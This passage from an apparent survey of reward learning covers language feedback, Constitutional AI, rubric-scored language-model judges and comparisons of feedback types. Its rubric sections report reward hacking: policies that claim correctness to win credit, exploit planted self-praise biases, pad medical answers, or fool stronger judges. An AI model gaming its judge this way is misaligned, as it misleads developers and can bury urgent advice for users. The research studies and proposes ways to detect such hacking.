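A sentence is evidence about the reward only if the learner connects its words to the right features of the world. The mushroom model assumes that the learner does this. In the flight game, the program that matched remarks to flights picked the right one 74% of the time, and its mistakes carried over into the inferred preferences. Leaving out the rounds it got wrong increased the full method's lead over the method that used only stated preferences from 2 to 6 percentage points after six remarks. The program was built on BERT, an early language model, so a program built on a current model would probably make fewer mistakes.

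Even people teach badly in words when they don't share the learner's view of the task. In *Show or Tell?*, Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020) hid the shapes and colours from some of the teachers in a collecting game, showing them only the value of each object. Learners who chatted with a teacher who saw everything averaged 100 points. Those whose teacher couldn't see the shapes and colours averaged 59, the same as learners with no teacher. These teachers couldn't name the features that mattered, so they made remarks such as "top left corner is the best", which were accurate but didn't help in the next round. Learners who watched a demonstration scored about 100 whether or not the teacher could see the shapes and colours.

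Some errors are easy to detect. In *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language* (2026), a grounding step rejects actions the robot can't carry out in its surroundings as it currently represents them. This would stop the robot from trying to fetch a cup that isn't there, but it could still fetch the wrong cup. The risk of this kind of mistake is probably greatest with things the learner has never encountered, which is also where language could help most.

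The household robot example shows how serious a grounding error can be. When the robot's owner says, "Keep off the paint," the instruction stands for a 5-minute detour, which she prefers to a 3-minute crossing. The times are the same as in the rug example, so with β = 1, a robot that understands the word "paint" raises its probability that b = 4 from 0.5 to 0.881, as it would after one comparison between the two routes.

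Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the robot has attached "paint" to something unrelated, such as the shiny tiles by the door. The instruction then changes its belief about the tiles and leaves its belief in b = 4 at 0.5. A robot that allows for this possibility averages the two cases:

0.8 × 0.881 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.805.

The weights stay at 0.8 and 0.2 if the robot began with the same beliefs about tiles as about paint, because the instruction is then equally likely under either meaning.

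If she says it again, and each repetition counts as a fresh choice, a robot that understands the word reaches 0.982. The average becomes 0.8 × 0.982 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.886. A third time brings it to 0.898. With endless repetition, the first figure approaches 1 and the average approaches

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9,

which it never passes. Repetition makes it less likely that she misspoke, but the robot misunderstands the word in the same way every time, so the error behaves like bias and not like noise. A robot that ignores the possibility is worse off. One time in five, it becomes almost certain that the tiles are harmful and learns nothing about the paint.

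Using different words can raise the limit. If she also says, "Don't drive through the wet patch," and the robot has an independent 20% chance of misunderstanding that phrase, it misunderstands both only 4% of the time, and the limit rises to about 0.98. She could also point at the paint or choose between two routes on a screen, neither of which depends on the word.

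## Written principles and rubrics scored by language models

A company that trains a language model can't comment on each of the millions of different requests the model has to cover, so developers write down what they want once and have another language model apply the text. That second model may compare two answers under written principles, score an answer against a rubric (a written list of criteria), or write a reward function as computer code. Researchers call the model doing either of the first two tasks a language-model judge.

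### From principles to comparisons

Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in 2022. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Developers write a list of principles, called the constitution. They then collect answers to harmful requests from a model that follows instructions even when the results are harmful. A copy of the model criticises each answer under one randomly selected principle, and the model revises the answer. After several rounds, each with a new principle, developers train a model on the revised answers.

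The new model then gives two answers to the same prompt, and a judge decides which one better fits a randomly selected principle. Under one principle, the judge picks the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person would more likely say". Developers fit a reward model to the judge's choices instead of human labels, then train the policy on the reward model's scores. The reward model is trained on which answer won but not on which principle the judge used, and it has the same limits as one trained on people's comparisons.

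Some developers have since written much longer documents, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which combines general principles with specific rules. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) note in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* that language models supply much of the signal used to train models to follow such documents.

Robots can learn in a similar way. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) used a vision-language model to rank pictures of a simulated robot arm by its progress on a task, such as opening a drawer. They fitted a reward function to these rankings with the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of all the pictures, then the best of the rest, and so on. With two pictures, this is the Bradley–Terry model. The best version reached a mean success rate of 86% without a person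 labelling any pictures.

### From a rubric to a score

For a rubric, the judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion. The usual reward is

score = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria.

If a criterion names a fault, the answer can earn its weight by avoiding the fault.

Suppose a parent writes that their six-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.5 °C and asks what to do. One answer tells the parent in two sentences to get medical help now because a fever at this age needs an urgent check. The other has ten paragraphs on thermometers, fluids, clothing and signs of serious illness, and gives the same advice in the ninth.

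| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get medical help immediately | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains how to take a baby's temperature | 3 | No | Yes |
| Lists signs of serious illness | 2 | No | Yes |
| **Score** | | **0.5** | **1.0** |

A language model judge can apply a rubric correctly and still give a high score to an answer that leaves urgent advice until the ninth paragraph, which a frightened parent may never reach. This can happen when the rubric doesn't require urgent advice to come first. Training on these scores makes long answers more likely but doesn't teach the model to put the urgent advice earlier.

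Another problem with the sum is that a third answer that covers temperature and signs of illness but never mentions getting help also scores 0.5, the same as the short answer. A rubric score is a proxy reward, and a policy can raise it by meeting the easy criteria.

### From a description to code

Eureka, which Ma, Liang and colleagues published in 2023, is a well-known early system for writing rewards as code. A language model receives a task description and a simulator's source code, then writes, tests and revises reward functions as described earlier.

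Later systems vary this cycle, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares several of them. They produce ordinary written proxies, and one of these led a robot to press far too hard on a patient's arm. Code has an advantage over a judge because it gives the same behaviour the same score every time. People can also read it, although they can see what it measures more easily than what it leaves out.

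### Disagreement over what the text requires

Zhang and colleagues tested how consistently models apply the Model Spec. They gave three models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the full document and had each classify 5,000 answers by whether they complied with it. Pairs of models agreed on 68% to 77% of the answers. Claude flagged 48.1% as problematic and o3 flagged 35.5%. Flagging answers at random at those rates would produce 51% agreement, so the 68% agreement between these two models is modest. Zhang and colleagues designed the requests to force a choice between two values, so agreement is probably higher on everyday requests.

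He and colleagues had five judges apply 56 individual rules, adapted from the constitution for Anthropic's Claude models, to 1,000 real conversations. For 20 of the rules, the judges were not unanimous in more than half of the conversations. This measure magnifies small errors, because five judges who each erred independently 13% of the time would disagree in half of the cases. But for some vague rules, such as one requiring answers to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the judges disagreed in more than 85% of the conversations. Independent errors would produce that much disagreement only if each judge were wrong about a third of the time.

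Even when each principle is clear, somebody has to decide how to combine them. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, summarised datasets of comparisons as lists of principles, then used the lists to predict other comparisons. They tried two ways of applying each list. In one, a judge read all the principles and picked an answer. In the other, a model applied each principle separately, and a majority vote decided the answer. The two methods picked the same answer only 73% of the time.

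Different models applying the same principle to the same pair of answers agreed on the better one 73% of the time, while a single model agreed with itself 81% of the time when asked again. Much of the disagreement between models may therefore be inconsistency that a single model would also show. Developers can reduce this inconsistency by asking repeatedly, but that won't resolve real differences in how models interpret the principle.

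Better wording helps with both. When Clifford et al. removed weak principles and rewrote unclear ones using examples where they had failed, agreement between the two ways of applying a list rose from 73% to 78%. He et al. kept the rules unchanged and told the judges how to read them, for example narrowly or broadly. On the five most disputed rules, judges without such guidance disagreed the most or nearly the most. Some kinds of guidance worked for one rule but not for another, so developers would have to test the guidance on each rule.

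### Biases that a policy can find

Language-model judges share some biases with human raters and have others of their own. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine judges to compare pairs of answers. All nine favoured the answer shown first, despite instructions in the prompt not to. Developers can largely cancel this bias by presenting each pair in both orders. In Kohli's other tests, rewording the prompt changed the panel's accuracy by less than 1 percentage point.

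Other biases are harder to cancel. Gupta and Joshi report that one Llama judge with 70 billion parameters accepted, on average, 80.6% of responses that contained only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase, while o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, accepted 6.0%. Larger judges did not reliably accept fewer of these responses.

Judges can also reward answers for claiming to be good. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a training run in which answers began to claim that they were correct or met the rubric, and reports that their scores fell when a judge regraded them with instructions not to reward such claims alone. At one point in training, all eight answers received full marks on 41% of prompts, so the policy could no longer learn from the rubric scores which of those answers was better.

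Long answers score higher partly because of the rubric, since they have room to meet more criteria. A judge may also favour length itself, but the judge in the fever example gave the long answer a higher score without that bias, so telling it to ignore length would not change the score.

Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour text from its own model family, is one reason to evaluate the finished policy with a judge from a different family. That judge should also come from a different family than the judge that supplied the reward. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), scores from a judge in the training judge's family showed a smaller decline in the quality of medical answers than an outside judge's scores did.

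#### How often judges misread a criterion

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared possible training judges with a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). The judges checked answers to 2,000 prompts, half of them medical and half scientific. The table shows errors as a share of all verdicts, where an error is a verdict that differs from the panel's majority.

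| Judge | Medicine: wrongly credited | Medicine: wrongly denied | Science: wrongly credited | Science: wrongly denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

All three judges gave undeserved credit more often than they withheld deserved credit, and the weakest judge gave credit almost indiscriminately. Undeserved credit is the more dangerous error because a policy can learn to produce responses that the judge wrongly credits.

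Mahmoud and colleagues found three main kinds of wrongful credit during training, all about equally common. Judges accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, inferred a claim the answer never made, or accepted a mention of the right topic in place of the specific point. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in similar proportions.

### Why nine judges count as two

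If judges made independent errors, a developer could add judges until a majority was almost always right. Kohli tested this by having nine models from seven families label 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A label counted as correct if it matched the majority label from 100 people.

Suppose each pair of judges has an average correlation φ between their errors. The number of independent votes that would provide the same information as k judges is roughly

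k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ).

For nine judges with a correlation of 0.391, this gives 9 ÷ 4.13 = 2.18 votes. Adding more judges of this kind can never raise the number above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% in a simulation with independent errors. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Even when they were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

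Some of these errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, because the standard was only a majority opinion, but ambiguity doesn't explain the whole result. On a test of paired answers with definite labels, the nine judges were worth 1.99 votes, although the panel was right 92.7% of the time. Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes. That comparison somewhat favours people, since the same annotators supplied the standard.

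Using different companies' models helped little in Kohli's test, where each of the three most correlated pairs of judges combined models from different families. Family mattered more in *SynthAVE* (2026), which used judges to check product labels. The average correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them, and 21 combinations of models and prompts were worth about 2.6 independent votes. That panel still beat each of its members, so panels can be useful, but they provide much less evidence than the number of judges suggests.

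Shared errors also weaken the usual check on a training judge, which is whether a stronger judge agrees with it. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which policies trained with reasoning models as judges also fooled the stronger judge. One policy achieved an 89.6% win rate on a creative-writing benchmark by doing so.

### What happens when policies train on rubrics

Training on rubrics often improves a model. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained 4-billion-parameter models on rubrics for medicine, science, dialogue and writing. Two judges who saw no rubric then compared the trained models' answers with the original model's.

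| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model | GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |

Both judges almost always preferred the trained model's writing but usually preferred the untrained model's medical answers. Their verdicts on science were nearly opposite. Accuracy on a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, which can be scored without a judge, rose from 41.1% to 44.7%, so the training helped at least somewhat in science.

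#### When the judge is weak

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. Every 25 steps, they calculated what share of the credit the policy had just begun to receive on rubric criteria all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The weak judge's scores kept rising after the panel's had levelled off.

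Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect this without a panel. They collected the policy's answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared how likely the policy was to give those answers with and without the rubric. The gap between the two probabilities narrowed as the policy learned the rubric's criteria. With a weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing partway through training, within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked. Developers can use this signal to decide when to stop training.

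#### When the rubric is incomplete

Even with the strong judge, the panel's verdict on medical training depended on whether it used the rubric. The panel's three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they applied the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without one. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

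Mahmoud and colleagues blame what the rubrics contain. About 90% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact or a warning, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. During training, the policy met more of the criteria for including something (42.5%, up from 27.6%) and slightly fewer of the others. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by training on rubrics with different weights, and they ran each experiment only once.

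#### When criteria offset one another

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* offers another explanation: when criterion scores are summed, an answer can make up for failing an important criterion by meeting easy ones. Training raised the medical model's rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physicians' separate criteria for getting the main decision right fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers became four times as long. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

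The researchers showed that the reward encouraged this before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and scored them again. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Paraphrasing alone moved the score by about 1 point, so the deletion had no clear effect.

Their remedy is to group related criteria and give credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Suppose the three criteria in the fever example form one group. The answer that never mentions getting help now scores 0 instead of 0.5, and adding the urgent advice raises its score to 1. The long answer still scores 1, so each group also has a failure clause, which here might deny credit if the urgent advice comes after other material. The short answer scores 0, which seems harsh, but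 the actual method adds up the scores of two to five groups for each prompt, so an answer that fails one group can still earn part of the total.

The new grouping raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8 without lowering the rubric score. Shortening the answers by 42% had not helped. The untrained model had scored 54.1, so the new grouping recovered only 38% of the loss. Criteria in different groups can still offset one another, and some of the remaining loss may come from faults that no criterion mentions. A language model applied the physicians' criteria, so we don't know whether physicians would see a decline of the same size.

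In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) report a similar pattern in chat, science and medicine. Scores for some aspects of quality fell as the total rubric score rose. They made training more stable by comparing answers on each aspect separately, so that aspects with many criteria didn't dominate.

#### Planting a bias on purpose

In most training runs, nobody knows exactly which biases a judge has, so Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added known ones in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They gave answers a bonus of 0.5 for a feature such as self-praise, certain words or a particular layout, and tracked the score with and without the bonus. In six of eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bias, after 68 to 478 training steps.

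The policy found a bias sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers. Ordinary training then made the feature more common before the bonus had much effect. The policy was slower to exploit features that were more common in bad answers. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

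### Principles that people can read

A clear advantage of written principles over a large set of comparisons is that people can read, debate and change them before training begins. In the Collective Constitutional AI project, about 1,000 adults in the United States proposed more than 1,100 statements and cast over 38,000 votes on them. Anthropic wrote a constitution from the statements that had enough support.

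Principles also need few human labels. HelpSteer3 needed thousands of people to label its comparisons, and changing the criteria for a good answer would have meant collecting many of the labels again. After a change to a constitution, a judge can produce new comparisons in hours.

The main objection to using written principles is that the text alone doesn't determine the reward, because the judge's training fills in whatever the text leaves open. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that principles can't provide their own interpretation. A model told to be good for humanity has to rely on ideas about goodness that come from its training data and that nobody wrote down or voted on. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues add that the judge's blind spots and biases carry over into the reward, and the policy can learn to exploit them.

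This reliance on training also makes short principles useful, because nobody has to define "polite" for a modern language model. The objection is strongest where reasonable readers would disagree, as they often do when principles conflict.

#### A curriculum without evolution

One of Zhang and colleagues' test cases shows both sides of the argument. A parent who wants to home-school their children asks for a science curriculum that leaves out evolution and climate change, which conflict with the family's beliefs, but still prepares the children for college. An OpenAI model supplied a detailed outline without either topic and mentioned the importance of a well-rounded education.

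Under the Model Spec, models should help users on their own terms and be factually reliable. As a judge, o3 rated the answer compliant because the request was permissible and the outline contained nothing false, but Claude 4 Sonnet rated it non-compliant because it deliberately omitted well-established science.

The written text shows that the judges disagree about whether leaving something out counts as being inaccurate, whereas two opposite human labels would show only that people disagreed. People can debate that question and add a rule, for example that an answer may omit a topic at the user's request if it explains the drawbacks of leaving it out.

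Until someone adds such a rule, however, the choice of judge determines whether training rewards the outline. Asking the same judge again won't help if it interprets the principle the same way each time, just as repeating "paint" didn't help a robot that had misunderstood the word. Judges could still interpret the new rule differently. One might accept the remark about a well-rounded education as an explanation of the drawback, while another might require a warning that college biology courses assume knowledge of evolution.

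The method of combining principles also matters. Constitutional AI, as Anthropic described it in 2022, selects one principle at random for each comparison, so the number of similar principles on the list can settle a trade-off even if nobody intended it to. Suppose the constitution has one principle about helping and one about accuracy, the two principles favour opposite answers, and the judge applies both without error. The labels then split evenly, and the reward model scores the two answers equally. If the developers add a second principle about accuracy, the more accurate answer wins two comparisons out of three, and its reward is higher by log 2, or about 0.69.

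A rubric makes the trade-off explicit through its weights, but somebody has to choose them before seeing the answers. Ranking the principles instead doesn't always work either. He and colleagues gave GPT-4 Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which have a strict order of priority, and asked it to operate an elevator during a reported virus lockdown. A couple who seemed unaware of the lockdown wanted to go to the lobby. GPT-4 decided to lock them in, since the first law forbids a robot to let humans come to harm. It later let them out on the grounds that keeping them there would do more harm than good. The order of the laws didn't resolve the conflict because both kinds of harm fell under the same law.

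Clifford and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating a constitution together with the model that applies it. Switching to a new judge may change the reward even if the text stays the same, so a developer who switches should repeat the tests on cases like these.

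## The three sources compared on the same tasks

Comparisons, proxy rewards and written principles all take time to produce, so a developer choosing between them needs to know how much information a learner can get from each. Information theory gives an upper limit on that amount, measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

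### The most that one item can carry

A message chosen from n possible ones carries at most log₂ n bits about the reward. A pairwise comparison has two possible answers, so it carries at most 1 bit. A sentence from a menu of 25 carries at most log₂ 25, or about 4.6 bits. The guides in the mushroom experiment by Sumers and colleagues had nine instructions and 30 descriptions to choose from, so each remark could carry up to log₂ 39, or about 5.3 bits.

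A proxy reward seems to carry far more. A designer who sets 50 weights to three digits each has 10¹⁵⁰ possible proxies to choose from, which would allow 498 bits. Under the model of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, however, most of those digits are worthless as evidence, because a proxy p counts only through ψ(p), the behaviour it produces in the training setting. Suppose that n(ξ) different proxies all produce the same behaviour ξ. They are all equally likely, so

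P(the designer writes p) = P(the designer's proxy produces ξ) ÷ n(ξ).

The true reward affects the first term but not n(ξ), so n(ξ) cancels out of Bayes' rule. Once the learner knows the behaviour, knowing which proxy produced it adds no information about the true reward. If the possible proxies can produce K distinct behaviours in the training setting, a proxy carries at most log₂ K bits about the true reward.

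In a room with two routes, K is 2, so a proxy gives at most 1 bit, the same limit as for one comparison. Adding training rooms raises the limit slowly. Suppose the designer tests the household robot in ten rooms, where going round the rug takes 1 extra minute in the first, 2 in the second, and so on up to 10. The penalty a determines how many of these detours the robot takes, from none to all ten, so there are 11 possible behaviours and the limit is 3.5 bits. Four well-chosen comparisons would locate a just as precisely if the person made no mistakes.

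This limit applies only if the robot always takes the route with the highest score. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' designer expects the robot only to tend to take that route, so raising a from 4 to 5 slightly changes how often it takes each one. This creates more distinct behaviours and loosens the limit. The limit also depends on the designer having chosen every number for its effect in the training setting. If she wrote b = 4 because she remembered the wet paint at home, her choice is useful evidence, but a learner using this model will ignore it.

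### Why capacity is not information about the reward

A message can use its full capacity without revealing anything about the reward. The information it gives about the reward is

uncertainty about the message − uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the reward.

A label gives no information about the reward if somebody chose it by tossing a coin, because both terms are then 1 bit, or if everybody would give the same answer whatever they thought of rugs, because both terms are then zero. In the household example, a label on the two routes gives 0.47 bits at β = 1, and the person's mistakes account for the other 0.53. At β = 0.1, the same label gives only 0.007 bits.

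Each of the 30 descriptions in the mushroom experiment pairs one of six colours and textures with one of five values, from −2 to +2, so the guide's choice of description can convey at most log₂ 30, or 4.9 bits. "Spotted is worth +1" rules out four of the five values for spots, which gives a literal listener log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, about the reward. The other 2.6 bits are in the guide's choice of which feature to mention, and the listener can use them only by working out why the guide chose it.

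The choice of questions also affects how much each kind of feedback teaches. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, a simulated teacher who knew the true reward gave feedback on mazes that contained lava. When a program picked the questions at random, emergency stops taught the learner more than comparisons did, although a stop usually constrains the reward less than a comparison does. Stops happened just before the robot entered lava, whereas two random paths rarely differed in whether they touched it.

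The same work proves that even unlimited feedback in one environment leaves part of the reward unidentified if another environment involves a trade-off that never arises in the first. In ordinary grids, a method that chose both the environments and the questions learned rewards that led to the best behaviour in ten unseen layouts. Random choice under the same budget did worse, even though its comparisons came from slightly more environments (7.2 on average, against 6.3).

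### What the direct tests cover

None of the studies that directly compare kinds of feedback covers all three sources. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* and *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) compare preference comparisons with ratings, demonstrations and other feedback, but neither includes proxy rewards or natural language. *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares preference comparisons with natural language but does not include proxy rewards. Any ranking of all three therefore has to combine results from different tasks.

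#### Ten thousand items of each kind

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* has the widest of these tests, with ten simulated tasks that include walking robots, motorway driving and a robot arm. For each task, a program generated 10,000 items of each of six kinds of feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions, and comparisons between descriptions. With error-free feedback, the two kinds based on descriptions generally led to the best policies. Other kinds often matched or beat comparisons, and demonstrations worked best for a swimming robot.

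The researchers then added random errors of similar size to each kind of feedback. Rewards learned from descriptions stayed closest to the true reward, while those learned from ratings and comparisons lost more accuracy. The errors reduced the policies' performance less than the rewards' accuracy. A policy's performance was hard to predict from how closely its learned reward matched the true one. On one humanoid robot task, rewards that correlated weakly with the true reward still produced nearly expert behaviour.

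The "descriptions" contained no words, so this result does not show that language is the best source. A program sorted recorded moments into 10,000 groups of similar situations and gave each group its average true reward as a number. The result does show that scores for types of situation would be robust evidence if people could supply them, which the researchers acknowledge would be difficult. Equal numbers of items also don't mean equal effort or information, since each description came with a number and each comparison with a single choice. Comparisons did relatively well when there were few items, but this finding is tentative because the researchers made the smaller datasets by sampling from the full ones, which may have put ratings and descriptions at a disadvantage.

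The kind of error matters as much as the amount. The simulated errors were mostly on clips of similar quality, and the researchers note that this may understate human error, since people also press the wrong button. *Residual Reward Models* distinguishes teachers who are unreliable only on close pairs from those who reverse labels on easy and hard pairs alike. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small vision-language model mislabeled 45.8% of the pairs, yet the agent still learned its task because most of the errors were on pairs of similar images. With the same share of errors spread evenly over all pairs, the agent failed completely.

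#### What each kind reveals and misses

Baur and colleagues mapped what a learner infers from each of four kinds of simulated feedback in small grid worlds. Demonstrations taught the learner the reward along the expert's path but left it uncertain about most other squares. Comparisons covered more of the grid, but the learner sometimes gave a high reward to squares that paths often pass through on the way to something better. This is probably because each label applies to a whole path and doesn't identify the square that made it good. Ratings showed where the goal was but little about the area around it. Stops, in which a supervisor interrupts the robot, showed which places to avoid but not where to go.

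The next table shows how well policies performed after learning from one kind of feedback. A random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores about 100. The learner received 64 items of feedback on the grids and 256 on the landing task, except that the researchers capped the number of demonstrations.

| Task | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
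| Grid with a cliff | 59.0 | 45.4 | 61.6 | 16.9 |
| Grid with a rare reward | 70.0 | 60.7 | 64.7 | 15.0 |
| Grid with a trap | 74.5 | 45.0 | 59.2 | 41.7 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 47.5 | 115.7 | 56.6 | 69.3 |

Comparisons did well on the grids but worst of all on the landing task. Standard errors on the first two grids were around 10 points, so the small gaps there between comparisons and ratings mean little. The ranking also depends on how much feedback the learner gets. In another experiment on the cliff grid, the learner scored 84.1 with 256 stops and 59.2 with 64 comparisons. Those amounts may still be fair if a supervisor can press a stop button four times in the time it takes to compare two paths, but nobody measured this.

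Baur and colleagues also tested a learner that overestimated how reliable its feedback was. They made the comparisons almost random (β = 0.01) while the learner assumed β = 5, and its score on the grid with a rare reward fell from 80 to 20. When demonstrations were much less reliable than the learner assumed, the score fell even more, from 95 to 10.

#### Comparisons against remarks

Hirota and colleagues provide the only one of these tests in which real people gave both comparisons and words. Their method uses comparative remarks such as "move farther from the stove". Before it meets any user, a model learns from pairs of recorded robot movements, each with a sentence about how the two differ. It represents a movement as a list of numbers, φ, and a sentence as a change to those numbers, ψ. If the user sees a movement and asks for a change, φ + ψ represents an imaginary movement with that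 change made. The learner treats the remark as a comparison that the imaginary movement won:

log-odds = r(φ + ψ) − r(φ).

It also assumes that the imagined movement would be better than those that other remarks would have produced, since the user could have asked for any of them. One remark therefore yields several comparisons. In simulation, using both inferences worked better than using either alone.

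Ten people then taught a real robot arm to pick up a spoon without hitting a pan. Each person answered 20 questions by comparing two movements and another 20 by typing a remark about one movement. Half the people started with the comparisons and the rest with the remarks. After every five questions, they rated the movement that the learned reward ranked highest.

| | Remarks | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
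| Satisfied that it saved time | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Satisfied that it was convenient | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Satisfied that it adapted to them | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

People rated the robot's movements over the session higher when they gave remarks (p < 0.05), and survey scores averaged 23.9% higher. They also spent 11.3% less time per question, despite having to type, because they had only one movement to watch.

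These results favour language over comparisons, but the test conditions also slightly favoured language. The same ten people had just finished another study in which they guided the robot with remarks, so they had practised only that method. The language method also depended on 321 recorded movements and 496 sentences that the researchers had prepared for this kitchen, work that is not counted in the 20 questions. The comparisons used random pairs, and better-chosen pairs might have narrowed the gap, although choosing movements for their expected information made no statistically significant difference to the ratings when people gave remarks. With only 32 movements to choose from, there was little room for improvement.

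The simulation results were consistent with the user study. Remarks led to accurate predictions of simulated users' choices after fewer questions than comparisons did. With comparisons, the predictions kept improving while the movement that the learner ranked highest got worse, so getting better at predicting ordinary choices does not guarantee getting better at finding the best option. But the simulated users knew the ideal movement and usually mentioned the feature on which the robot fell furthest short of it, weighted by how much they cared about each feature, whereas real users may mention whatever they notice first.

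### Should language replace comparisons?

Hirota and colleagues argue that language is preferable to comparisons because it carries more information about what people want. The extra information improves the learned reward only if people can state what they want, the learner interprets their words correctly, and the information is relevant to the reward.

Theory supports the argument when such conditions hold. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) analyses a learner that never observes its reward and has only verbal feedback. Suppose it must find a five-step solution with ten candidates for each step. If it learns only whether the whole solution is right, it may need up to 100,000 attempts. If someone points out the first mistake each time, it needs at most about 50, and if they also correct the mistake, about five. *Critique-GRPO*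 (2025) applies the same analysis to written critiques of a language model's reasoning.

Xu and colleagues' guarantee requires that the true hypothesis is among those the learner considers, that the learner can check a hypothesis against a remark, and that the true hypothesis fits the remarks best on average. Their analysis compares verbal feedback with a right-or-wrong mark, and their experiments, on the games Battleship and Minesweeper, compare ways of using verbal feedback, so neither directly shows that it works better than pairwise comparisons.

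#### Can people state what they want?

People can describe what they want when the things they care about have names. In the spoon task, these were the robot's speed, its distance from the pan and whether it got the spoon. The robot's backflip is harder to describe, since people could recognise a better attempt without being able to specify the motion. Comparative remarks require less of the speaker than a full specification, because "tuck in earlier" may be easy to say after watching a failed flip. Even so, more of Hirota and colleagues' participants found preference comparisons convenient than found remarks convenient. People can describe what they want for some tasks and some aspects of a task, and where they can't, they can still choose between two options.

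#### Does the learner decode the words?

Hirota and colleagues' model correctly judged whether a sentence matched the difference between two movements 84.9% of the time in one simulated environment and 82.9% in the other, where guessing would give 50%. Words can still be more informative than comparisons at this error rate. Suppose people use six remarks equally often, and the learner recognises the right one 85% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other five at random. Each remark then carries 1.6 bits, compared with 2.6 without errors, which is still more than a perfect comparison carries.

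The calculation depends on the mistakes being random. If the learner always confuses the same two words, repetition won't help, as with the robot that misunderstood "paint". Hirota and colleagues' model was built on T5, a language model from 2020, and a current model would surely decode ordinary sentences better. But it would still have to connect those sentences to the right features of the robot's movements. Their method also handles only objects that appeared in its training data, and they leave vaguer requests, such as "Be careful around that stove", to future work.

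#### Does the extra content concern the reward?

Much of the variation between sentences is in wording that has no bearing on the reward. The 496 sentences for the spoon task describe only three features. If each feature can go up or down, there are six different requests, so a sentence can provide at most 2.6 bits about the reward, compared with 9 bits if all 496 had different meanings.

A remark can also help the learner act while giving it little information about the reward. Xu and colleagues describe feedback that reveals only the best action. The learner can act perfectly at once, but it has learned nothing that would help it choose among different actions later. Instructions are often close to this, as in the mushroom example.

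The argument therefore holds for tasks like picking up the spoon, where the relevant features have names and the learner has seen them. It does not justify giving up comparisons in general, because remarks help least with qualities that people can recognise but not name.

### The three sources side by side

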